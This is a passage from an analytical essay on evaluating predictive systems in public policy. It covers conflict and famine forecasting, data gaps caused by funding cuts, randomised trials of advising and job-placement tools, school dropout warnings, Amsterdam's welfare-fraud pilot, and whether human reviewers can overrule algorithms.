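The VIEWS forecast was fairly good at identifying which long-running conflicts would stay deadly, but much worse where fighting escalated or subsided quickly. A ceasefire can depend on a few leaders, and PRIO's summary of the inputs lists none that would reflect negotiations before the killing slows. CAST has an input for ceasefires, peace talks and prisoner exchanges in the previous six months. An auditor could test whether this input helps by removing it and scoring the forecasts again for countries where talks had begun. One annual forecast is too little to judge either system. VIEWS issues a new forecast each month, so the auditor should score all those made the same number of months ahead.

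The choice of what to forecast matters as much as the size of the forecast error. State-based deaths exclude one-sided violence, in which an armed group or government kills civilians who are not fighting back. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports extensive massacres after a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in 2025. It counts such killings as one-sided violence, so a perfect forecast of state-based deaths would have missed them. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, one-sided violence caused 982 deaths and state-based conflict caused 545 in early 2026, according to the provisional figures. An aid agency that wants to protect civilians needs a forecast of both.

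### Who can report from a war zone

UCDP can count a death only if somebody reports it. According to its codebook, the event data are meant for comparing patterns across countries and years rather than for giving the most complete picture of one conflict at one moment. They are therefore less suited to a forecaster who needs the number of deaths in one province this month.

Suppose 200 people a month are dying in a province when an armed group expels the reporters, and afterwards only 50 deaths a month are recorded. A model trained on that record will learn to predict about 50, and the record will appear to confirm the prediction. This is the selective-labels problem again, with reporters in place of inspectors, except that a party to the war may be choosing where the reporters go.

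Counts also change as reports arrive. VIEWS worked from 59,600 recorded deaths in Ukraine for the first ten months of 2025. Uppsala University later put the toll of the whole war for that year at 94,700 or more. The difference is 35,100 deaths, which would be almost three times the earlier monthly rate if they had all occurred in Ukraine in the last two months. Deaths inside Russia explain part of the difference, and *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) lists 10,243 of those in the year to July 2025. Late reports and revisions probably explain much of the rest, in which case VIEWS started from a figure that was too low.

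An auditor can test this dependency in several ways:

- Keep a copy of the data as they stood on the day of each forecast. Run the model on that copy and on the final version, and see how far the forecast moves.
- List the dates when reporters or survey teams lost access to an area, and check whether recorded deaths fell at the same time. A fall on those dates calls for evidence that doesn't depend on access, such as satellite images or interviews with people who have fled.
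- Delete half the events in one province and run the model again. If the province drops off the warning list, the warning depends on reporting that the province may soon lose.
- Check that the figures are possible. In the mid-2026 data for Lebanon, the best estimate of deaths is 4,365, but the "high" estimate is only 4,065.

Agreement between VIEWS and CAST is weak evidence that both are right. VIEWS uses ACLED data as one of its predictors, according to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), PRIO's annual report on a project to forecast humanitarian need. If ACLED's researchers lose their sources in a province, both systems may miss the same killings.

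### Who pays for the data

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) shows how quickly a donor can interrupt a forecast. The United States set it up in 1985 after famines in Africa. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices, satellite images and knowledge of local livelihoods to project food needs about eight months ahead.

Context's *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts* reports that the American aid agency USAID ordered the contractor managing FEWS NET to stop work on 27 January 2025, and that the website went offline two days later. The network relaunched the site with a June 2025 update. FEWS NET (2025) said that regular reporting would return over the following months and that staff would work to fill the gaps the pause had left in data collection. The network was still coming back in August, according to GBH's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and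 a U.S. alert plan* (2025). Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* describes a plan to move its management to the State Department.

A second interruption followed in 2026. In June, FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) predicted that Yemen would be among the four countries with the most people in need of food aid that December. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that the August edition left out Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan. The United States had already cut its aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now heads Refugees International, told NPR that continued reporting would have documented the damage done by the government's own decisions. The State Department said that coverage has always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and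 promised at the end of August that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

Konyndyk infers the motive, but the feedback loop does not depend on that motive. When one government pays for both the aid and the measurements, a single budget cut can increase hunger and remove the evidence of the increase. Officials who then look for proof that the cut did harm will find less of it.

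Other sources may not fill the gap. The Center for Global Development reports that the World Food Programme has reduced its survey sample sizes and stopped monitoring some places it considers less vulnerable. In Sudan, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place. PRIO also reports that the database built for VIEWS in 2020–21 became very hard to maintain, especially after staff changes, and that the work cost more than expected.

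To test for this dependency, an auditor should record who pays for each input and when the funding ends, then remove each donor's data in turn and rerun last year's forecasts. The auditor should also check what users see when data are missing. Somalia appeared as a grey outline on FEWS NET's map, so Konyndyk could at least see that something was wrong. If a model filled the gap with last year's value, the map would show a normal colour and users would have no reason to ask whether data were missing.

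### When governments and armed groups read the forecast

A government that sees one of its provinces near the top of a published list might send mediators or troops, or it might close the province to survey teams. Sending mediators or troops could change the number of deaths, while closing the province would change only the number recorded. An armed group might attack sooner if it expected the list to bring peacekeepers.

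The evidence for such reactions is mostly indirect. NPR reports that governments are often reluctant to call a food crisis a famine because they fear losing investment. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, warned that these systems lose credibility if governments can influence them, including by deciding where anyone may collect data. Governments therefore have a motive and a way to interfere, but this does not show that any of them has changed its conduct because of a conflict forecast.

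PRIO, which helps develop VIEWS, knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use the system's forecasts for internal planning, but it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. It therefore cannot give the model data on which forecasts led to action.

An auditor can test whether a warning list affects the places on it by comparing those just above and just below its cut-off. This is better than comparing a place before and after it is listed, because places usually enter a list when conditions there are already getting worse. ACLED (2023), for example, published the ten countries that CAST expected to be most violent the following month. The tenth and eleventh countries often have nearly the same forecast, but only the tenth gets the publicity. If the tenth more often closes areas to researchers or moves troops in the weeks afterwards, the list is probably having an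 effect. With only one pair a month, a clear answer would take years. A list of provinces would provide more cases, but the auditor would need records of access and troop movements that did not come from the governments concerned.

### When aid changes the outcome

Effective aid can make a sound warning look wrong, as follow-up care did for the hospital's readmission model. Suppose 100 districts look alike in the data, and 40 of them would fall into crisis without help. An agency acts in half of them and prevents half the crises there. There are then 20 crises in the districts it left alone and 10 in those it helped, an overall rate of 30 per cent. A model retrained without any record of the aid will predict a 30 per cent risk for such districts. If the agency acts only when the predicted risk is above 35 per cent, it will help none of them next time, and 40 will fall into crisis.

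Withdrawing aid causes the opposite error. Konyndyk told NPR that American money had helped the World Food Programme feed about 2 million Somalis a month, and that the number had fallen to 350,000, all on half rations. A model trained on data from before the cut would have learned how drought affects hunger when 2 million people are receiving food. It would underestimate hunger after the cut, even with perfect weather data.

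The remedy for both errors is to record the aid. The training data should list the date, place and size of each intervention, even if a donor cancelled it. An auditor can ask for this log and check whether the model's errors differ between places that received aid and places that didn't. Forecasts that are too high where aid arrived and too low where it stopped would suggest that the model is missing an input. The comparison can't measure how much the aid helped, because agencies choose where to send it.

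### Turning a forecast into a payment

Anticipatory action is meant to remove the delay between a warning and a decision. A donor, an aid agency and usually a government agree in advance on an index, a threshold and a plan. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money is released without a new round of appeals. In parametric insurance, the insurer similarly pays when an index reaches an agreed level, without sending anyone to assess the loss.

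The right threshold depends on costs and on how well early action works. Suppose it costs $2 million to act early in a district where a crisis would do $10 million of damage. If early action prevents half the damage, it saves an average of $5 million × *p*, where *p* is the chance of a crisis, so the saving exceeds the cost when *p* is above 40 per cent. If early action prevents only a quarter of the damage, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. An agency that chose 40 per cent because it overestimated the benefit would spend money in many districts where it should expect a loss. If early action really did prevent half the damage but the agency cautiously chose 80 per cent, it would not act in a district with a 70 per cent risk, where acting would save an average of $3.5 million for the $2 million spent.

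On the Kenya–Somalia border, a trigger that released money when more than seven deaths were forecast in a grid square would have funded 19 squares in early 2023. At least 12 of those payments would have gone to squares where deaths did not reach that level. Some of that money might still have done good, since people flee from one square to another, but a small fund could have run out before the next emergency.

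Conflict creates further difficulties for a contract:

- The number may change after payment is due. A policy that paid above 4,200 deaths in Lebanon would have paid on UCDP's best estimate for early 2026 and refused on its high one. The contract has to name the dataset, the estimate and the date of the version.
- The forecast may jump. VIEWS' projection for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled in one month. Requiring two months above the threshold would avoid paying for a brief error, but it would delay help when the jump was real.
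- The index may cover the wrong harm. Insurance tied to state-based deaths need not pay after a massacre of civilians.
- A party to the contract may influence the index. A government that would receive the money gains from a high count, while one that fears bad publicity gains from a low count.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with PRIO on a mechanism of this kind, which would combine a conflict index with financing for food crises. The partners are also developing a method for parametric insurance. PRIO describes the work as an attempt to build VIEWS forecasts into decisions automatically, as far as that is feasible. The financing mechanism had not launched when PRIO reported in February 2026, so there were no payments to audit.

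### Warnings without a response

Most forecasts come with no funding. *Warning Without Response* (Monnier, Benett and colleagues) argues that even sound warnings rarely lead to timely political action. Donors wait for more certainty and are busy with current crises. Mandates are unclear, so each institution can leave the response to another. In some places nobody has the staff or transport to act quickly. A warning that violence is likely may also lack an explanation, which leaves officials unsure whether to send a mediator, food or police.

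They do not count how many warnings went unanswered, so their essay explains how the gap arises better than it shows how wide it is. They also cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper which found that each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. That return comes from prevention, so even an accurate forecast yields none of it if nobody acts on it.

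*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), from a European Union workshop held that year, similarly lists turning data into usable advice among the problems that remain despite rapid technical progress. But better advice may not always be enough. In Somalia in 2026, donors reduced their funding while aid workers and the United Nations were publicly describing the hunger.

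Warnings sometimes work. Colin Thomas-Jensen, who advised USAID on national security in 2024, told NPR that FEWS NET's data let the agency choose specific towns and counties for food airdrops in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. Planners had forecasts for particular places months ahead, and the agency had the money to act.

In its report on VIEWS for 2025, PRIO rates its own involvement of local and national actors at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, "slight extent". As evidence, it cites a workshop for UN staff and a peace foundation working on Yemen, which a separate entry says had about a dozen participants. Otherwise, local and national actors help design and check the forecasts only through general exchanges with partner organisations. This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because people in a district may know that a road has closed or that two groups have made peace before either fact reaches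 a dataset.

Elsewhere, the report gives VIEWS the top mark for strengthening partners' ability to act early, because it is the leading public system and free to use. That shows partners could act on the forecasts, but PRIO says in the same report that it cannot find out what they decide. The 5,500 downloads from the UN's humanitarian data platform in 2025 don't show this either. An auditor should ask for a list of warnings, with the date on which somebody decided to act or not to act on each one.

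### What the systems add

Without even a flawed forecast, policymakers often rely on judgements shaped by whichever crisis is in the news. VIEWS and CAST apply the same definitions everywhere, so a donor can compare Burkina Faso with Syria, and they produce forecasts for a country whether or not foreign governments are interested in it. Monnier and colleagues complain that early-warning work concentrates on about 40 fragile states, and a global model can monitor the others cheaply. VIEWS also publishes its forecasts and code, so outsiders can check its mistakes, which they can't do with an intelligence agency's private assessment.

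These advantages are real but more limited than they seem. Even with a consistent definition, the quality of reporting varies between countries, and a forecast for a neglected country may rest on very few reports. The systems are most useful for deciding where people should look more closely.

Human analysts can supply some of what the data lack, such as news of a negotiation. The EU workshop judged it essential to combine AI tools with traditional qualitative analysis, and FEWS NET has long done something similar. Arithmetic gives some support for combining them. Suppose a model puts the chance of war at 20 per cent and an analyst puts it at 60 per cent, averaging 40 per cent. If war breaks out, the squared errors are 0.64 for the model and 0.16 for the analyst, with a mean of 0.40, while the combined forecast has an error of 0.36. If there is no war, the mean is 0.20 and the combined error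 is 0.16. The combined forecast's squared error is always lower than the mean of the two separate errors by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts.

The average can still do worse than the better of the two, as it does here in both cases. Averaging also doesn't help if the analyst sees the model's forecast first and moves towards it, because this removes the difference that produced the gain. An office that wants to know whether its analysts improve on the model should have them write down a probability before they see its forecast. It can then score the model, the analysts and the average on the same events, and compare them with a rule that predicts a repeat of last year.

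## Measuring whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes

Comparing forecasts with actual events shows how accurate they are, but an office adopts a predictive system to change what happens to people. Even an accurate system won't do that if staff ignore it or the help they offer doesn't work.

### From a score to an outcome

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an office that introduces a predictive system is changing its policy, and should evaluate that change as it would any other. The paper traces how a score affects an official's decision and how that decision affects the person's outcome. The usual accuracy test compares scores with outcomes in old records and leaves out the decision, so it can't show whether officials will decide differently once they see a score, or whether their new decisions will help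 anyone.

Suppose an employment office uses a model to flag 1,000 clients, 600 of whom would stay unemployed without help. Caseworkers offer a training course to half of those 600, and one in ten of the people offered it gets a job as a result, so the system helps 30 people. If a better model flagged 700 such clients among its 1,000, the system would help 35. It would help 60 if caseworkers offered the course to everyone flagged, or if the course worked twice as well. An accuracy test would detect only the first of these three improvements.

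A model's accuracy may not hold in a new setting. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test in which it missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Staff who receive that many alerts may stop reading them. A weak model might still improve outcomes, just by making officials more consistent.

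To measure a model's effect, an evaluation also needs to compare outcomes with the model to outcomes under what the organisation would do without it, such as following fixed priority categories or leaving the choice to staff. Johnson and Zhang coined the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative in 2022. If the organisation would otherwise have spent the money on two more caseworkers, the evaluation should compare the model with hiring them.

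### Randomising cases or offices

The most direct test is to show officials the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. They calculated a pretrial risk score for every defendant but showed it to the judge only in the randomly chosen cases. According to Liu and colleagues, seeing the score made judges more lenient towards women, but it made little difference to their decisions overall or to whether defendants later missed court or committed new crimes.

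This design assumes that what happens in one case doesn't affect another, and feedback can break that assumption in two ways. A judge who sees scores for half the defendants may learn which features lead to a bad score and apply that knowledge to the other half. Both groups then receive some of the treatment, and the trial underestimates its effect. Scarce staff time can make the trial overestimate the effect. If caseworkers spend more time on clients with scores and less on clients without them, employment might rise by 3 percentage points in the first group and fall by 3 in the second. The trial would then show a gain of 6 percentage points, even though overall employment among the office's clients hadn't changed.

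Randomising whole offices avoids most of this, because any shifting of time happens inside an office and counts towards its result. But it makes the estimate less precise, because clients of the same office share a labour market and a manager and so tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* clients per office and a correlation of *r* between their outcomes, the effective sample size is the total number of clients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 20 offices with 500 clients each and a correlation of only 0.02, the 10,000 clients provide about as much information as 910 independent ones.

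Retraining can distort an office-level trial too. If one model is retrained on records from all the offices, half its new data come from offices where no score has influenced the records. The model loses that clean data once every office adopts it, so it may perform better in the trial than it does afterwards. Expansion can also leave a service with too few staff. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, where its limited staff could not reach the extra patients in time.

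### The Swiss job-placement pilot

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes how Swiss employment offices tested a system that estimated which training or placement programme would most help each jobseeker. A random half of the caseworkers in several offices used the system, and all of them remained free to choose any programme.

The recommendations had almost no effect on which programmes jobseekers attended. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, 29 per cent of jobseekers in both groups went to one of the programmes that the system rated significantly best. Only 12 per cent went to the one it recommended most. For nearly two thirds of jobseekers, the caseworker never analysed the report. The researchers believe that caseworkers either trusted their own judgement more or feared that an outside tool would later restrict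 their freedom. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* notes that caseworkers in other countries, including Australia and South Korea, had been hostile to similar systems.

The pilot can't show whether the recommendations were any good, because too few people followed them. J-PAL suggests rewarding caseworkers who comply. That would probably change their decisions, but unless the office first tests the recommended programmes, it might reward caseworkers for repeating the system's mistakes. The office could run that test by randomly assigning jobseekers to one of two suitable programmes when the caseworker has no strong preference between them.

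### Georgia State's advising trial

A trial at 11 American public universities, led by Georgia State University, produced the most encouraging result. It enrolled more than 10,000 students who came from low-income families or whose parents were not graduates. From 2016, half of them, chosen at random, received extra advising. Each of these students had a dedicated adviser, and most advisers started with no more than 150 students. The advisers helped with degree plans and stepped in when alerts based partly on predictive analytics showed that a student might be going off course.

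Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, reports results after six years:

| Students | Number analysed | Graduated, usual advising | Graduated, extra advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 10,037 | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | 68% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 418 | 55% | 70% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 520 | 68% | 69% |

The 7-point gain at Georgia State had a p-value of 0.018, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 2 per cent of the time. But across 11 universities, the probability that at least one would show such a result by chance is about 18 per cent. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 5 points lower with the extra advising.

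There is a good reason not to dismiss Georgia State's result as luck. The university designed the programme and ran it for longer than the others, which stopped after three years. (Ithaka S+R says in one place that Georgia State continued for six years and in another that it stopped in spring 2020, after four.) The difference between Black students and others is harder to explain. Advisers recorded an average of 23.3 contacts with each Black student and 21.2 with each of the others, a gap that seems too small to explain why Black students gained 15 points and the others gained 1.

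The trial also can't show how much the predictions contributed, because it had no third group with dedicated advisers but no alerts. The 7 points measure the effect of the whole package, and smaller caseloads might account for all of it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers' judgement in the same experiment, notes that there is still little research on how officials interpret algorithmic recommendations.

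### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can compare people just above and just below a cut-off in the score, a method called regression discontinuity design. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The high-risk label applies to pupils whose estimated chance is below about 75.5 per cent. If pupils just below that line graduate more often than those just above it, the label has probably helped them.

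Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied it to four year groups with about 215,000 pupils. The system sorted them well. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those at high risk. The effect of the labels was much less clear:

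| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95 per cent interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a weak or null effect, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a below-average Wisconsin school and a very good one. The study would have needed roughly 7,700 pupils near the cut-off to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points. Trials that randomised schools give little reason for optimism. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, an early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not change suspensions or low grades.

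Feedback between cases may have inflated Wisconsin's estimate. The state advises schools to consider moderate-risk pupils only after those at high risk, so a busy counsellor might help high-risk pupils instead of moderate-risk ones, and the comparison would count both the first group's gain and the second group's loss. Retraining matters less within a single year, when all pupils face the same model, but the state fits a new model every year, so the pooled result is an average over several versions. The design provides no evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, including those most likely to drop out.

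Although accurate overall, the scores were also lower for White pupils than for non-White pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White pupils first, although one purpose of the system was to reduce racial gaps.

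Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. The graduation rate among the 11 per cent of pupils rated most at risk was 61 per cent for the first model and 68 per cent for the second. Each model would pick about 7,150 of the roughly 65,000 pupils in a year. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone not already close to certain to graduate, helping either group would produce about 360 extra graduates.

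That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both sets of pupils, which the study had too little data to establish. School-level targeting would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. Its main advantage is that it can fund smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be provided to individual pupils. In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts.

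### Introducing a system in stages

If a government introduces a system everywhere on one date, comparing outcomes before and after can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. Kentucky made such a statewide change in June 2011, when a new law required judges to give more weight to a pretrial risk score. Judges then released more defendants without requiring money bail, and White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with similar scores. If offices adopt a system in stages, preferably in random order, an evaluator can compare those that have started using it with those still waiting.

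The feedback loop can mislead evaluators who use this design. Suppose that, without a model, half of the clients at each of two employment offices would find work. Office A adopts a model in the first year and office B in the second. The model raises the share who find work by 2 percentage points in its first year of use and, after retraining, by 5 points in its second, both relative to having no model. Between the two years, the share rises from 52 to 55 per cent in office A and from 50 to 52 per cent in office B. An evaluator who used office A as the comparison for office B would subtract 3 from 2 and conclude that the model had lowered the share by 1 point.

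A harmful loop can produce the opposite mistake. If retraining turned the gain of 2 points into a loss of 1, office A would fall from 52 to 49 per cent while office B rose from 50 to 52, and the same subtraction would give an apparent benefit of 5 points. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing office B only with offices that haven't started, and keeping some of them waiting until after the first retraining. Offices can still affect each other, though. If office A's clients take jobs that would have gone to clients of a waiting office nearby, the comparison will overstate the benefit.

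### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, on live cases before deciding whether to keep it. The city had been working on the model since 2021. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes it as a replacement for reviewing applications at random. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data with 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city promised to decide after the pilot whether using the model was better for its citizens.

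Early tests revealed bias, so Amsterdam revised the model and tried it on real applicants in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained the model and the pilot data for an investigation published in 2025. According to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. City officials concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, and the city abandoned it.

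Distribution shift can undo this kind of correction. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest women with irregular incomes and 5 per cent of other honest women. If a third of the honest women in the old files have irregular incomes, the overall rate for women is 10 per cent, and the city can adjust the model until the rate for men is the same. If half the honest women who apply during the pilot have irregular incomes, the rate for women rises to 12.5 per cent and no longer matches the rate for men. This mechanism may explain Amsterdam's result, but that has not been established.

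The pilot served its purpose, although Lighthouse Reports calls it a failure. The model failed, and the pilot gave the city a reason to stop before the system became routine. Other authorities had less evidence about their models. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

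### Better prediction or more capacity

An office with money to spend can improve its model or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two for programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. Let β be the share of the population in that group and α the share that the office can interview. *R*² measures how much of the variation in people's outcomes the model explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If outcomes and predictions both follow bell curves, the share of the neediest people whom the office finds is

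*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √*R*²) / β.

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share lies, and Φ₂ gives the probability that two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of √*R*² both fall below their points.

Suppose an employment office has 10,000 clients and can interview 2,000 of them. It wants to find the 2,000 who will be out of work longest. It could pay for 500 more interviews or for data that would raise the *R*² of its predictions by 0.05.

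| Starting point | Found now | Extra found with 500 more interviews | Extra found with better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients chosen at random (*R*² = 0) | 400 | 100 | 190 |
| Typical model (*R*² = 0.20) | 812 | 143 | 59 |

An office with no model gains more from even a weak one than from the extra interviews. Once it has a typical model, the interviews find about 2.4 times as many extra people as the better data, a figure the paper calls the prediction-access ratio. If 500 interviews cost €50,000, the better data would be the better purchase only if it cost less than about €21,000. Improving predictions becomes the stronger investment again when the model is already close to perfect and the office can interview exactly as many people as it wants to find. The paper reports a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where larger expansions favoured interview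 capacity even more.

The formula counts people found, so it measures benefit only if the office has something useful to offer them. It also leaves out any harm from unnecessary interviews. That is reasonable when the office is offering help, but in a fraud office extra capacity means investigating more honest people.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, calculate such trade-offs from a programme's own data instead of assuming bell curves. For cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, they varied how many households the data covered, what share were eligible and how large the payments were. A budget is well balanced between such options when the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. Otherwise, the planner should move money to the options where an extra dollar brings more benefit.

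Whether a programme should look for more poor households can depend on what the search costs. Suppose a programme has $200 and knows of one household that earns $500 a year. Suppose also that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar matters less to a richer household. Paying the full $200 to that household adds ln(700/500) = 0.34 to welfare. If the programme already knows of a second household with the same income, paying $100 to each adds 2 × ln(600/500) = 0.36, which is better. But if it must first spend $40 on a survey to find the second household, each gets $80 and the gain falls to 0.30, so the programme should make the single $200 payment instead.

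The authors conclude that planners have no general rule for deciding which investment matters most. They cite the Wisconsin finding alongside a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals worked much better than targeting neighbourhoods. Their method makes the choice explicit, but the calculated benefit of a larger payment depends on the welfare formula the planner selects. A trial would still be needed to measure what families gain from the money.

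### Whether predictions should guide these decisions

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because everyone knows what an umbrella does. Deciding whether to pay for a rain dance is different because it requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. Hip replacement is an example of the umbrella kind of decision. The operation does little for a patient who will die before recovering from it, so a better forecast of survival would spare some patients pointless surgery.

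Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue the opposite in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean making decisions about individuals by predicting their futures with machine learning. They identify seven recurring flaws, including that accurate predictions needn't lead to good decisions, that the measured target often differs from the real goal, and that people have little means of contesting a forecast about themselves. In their view, these flaws undermine the legitimacy of such systems, whatever their developers promise. All four also co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues, which accepts that prediction is sometimes enough.

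Much of the disagreement depends on whether the effect of the decision is already known. Suppose an office has 100 places on a course that cuts the risk of long-term unemployment from 80 to 78 per cent for one group and from 50 to 40 per cent for another. Giving the places to the group at higher risk prevents two cases, while giving them to the group that benefits more prevents ten. The office may still decide that the first group deserves the places because its need is greater. Liu and colleagues ask only that the office make this choice openly, and an office that looked only at risk scores would not see that it had a choice to make.

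Defenders of prediction reply that the alternative is selection by people or by fixed rules, which also have faults. Decades of studies have found that statistical formulas usually match or beat experts making the same forecasts. Johnson and Zhang found that priority categories for American housing vouchers mixed several aims, such as rewarding local ties and meeting health needs, without a stated basis for balancing them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that a model only needs to be better than an organisation's current practice, and that many organisations resist describing that practice because it is embarrassing.

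This reply is strong against anyone who compares a model with an ideal official, but it is a weaker case for adopting a model. Most of the studies of experts and formulas measured the accuracy of forecasts, and the Swiss and Wisconsin results show that accurate forecasts may do little for the people concerned. Besides current practice, another alternative is a published rule, such as giving extra money to the schools with the lowest graduation rates, which is cheaper than a model and easier to challenge. An office that can randomise could assign some branches to current practice, some to a simple rule and some to the model, with the same budget for each, and compare the outcomes for everyone they serve, including people who were not selected.

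## Giving human reviewers the means to overrule the system

Caseworkers in the Swiss pilot were free to ignore the system's advice and mostly did. In many offices, the greater worry is that staff will approve whatever a system suggests. Governments usually promise human review, in which an official examines an output before or after it takes effect, and some laws require it. The official should catch the model's mistakes, consider facts the model lacks and answer for the decision.

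*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of human review. Officials can approve each decision, watch a system and step in on exceptions, or set its goals and check its overall results. A benefits office that lets software suspend payments and looks only at complaints uses the second form, even if it says on its website that staff are in charge.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. A rule that requires review can therefore make a faulty system look legitimate without correcting it. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the software to the front-line official who signed the decision. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of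 review works before they adopt a system.

### Officials who follow, ignore or improve on a score

The best evidence that review can work comes from a randomised trial with 4,681 children at a child protection agency in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For families chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

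Teams that saw the score did not simply follow it. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as teams without it did. The model used a family's past records but not the new allegation, which somebody read aloud before the team looked up the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone.

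The result is promising but statistically uncertain. Chance alone would produce a difference in injuries at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit gives a slightly stronger result (p = 0.046), but the researchers had registered only the six outcomes in advance, not the index. One check supports the result. The team tried and failed to look up the score for 11 per cent of the children assigned to it, and those children fared about as well as the control group. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also narrowed, though not by enough to rule out chance.

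Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), these better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. With only 62 judges, these patterns are suggestive, but they imply that extra information helps only officials who know which parts of it matter.

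Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on scores too much. In the Dane County trial, the judge followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when it was available. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, adds that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made decisions worse. But the courts are a poor guide to how a temporary reviewer in a benefits office would behave, because that reviewer lacks a judge's independence and experience of disagreeing with people.

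Experiments outside the courts show more deference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke a rule about what should count as emissions. Similarly, a reviewer in a benefits office might notice a mistyped wage but miss that the law exempts that kind of income.

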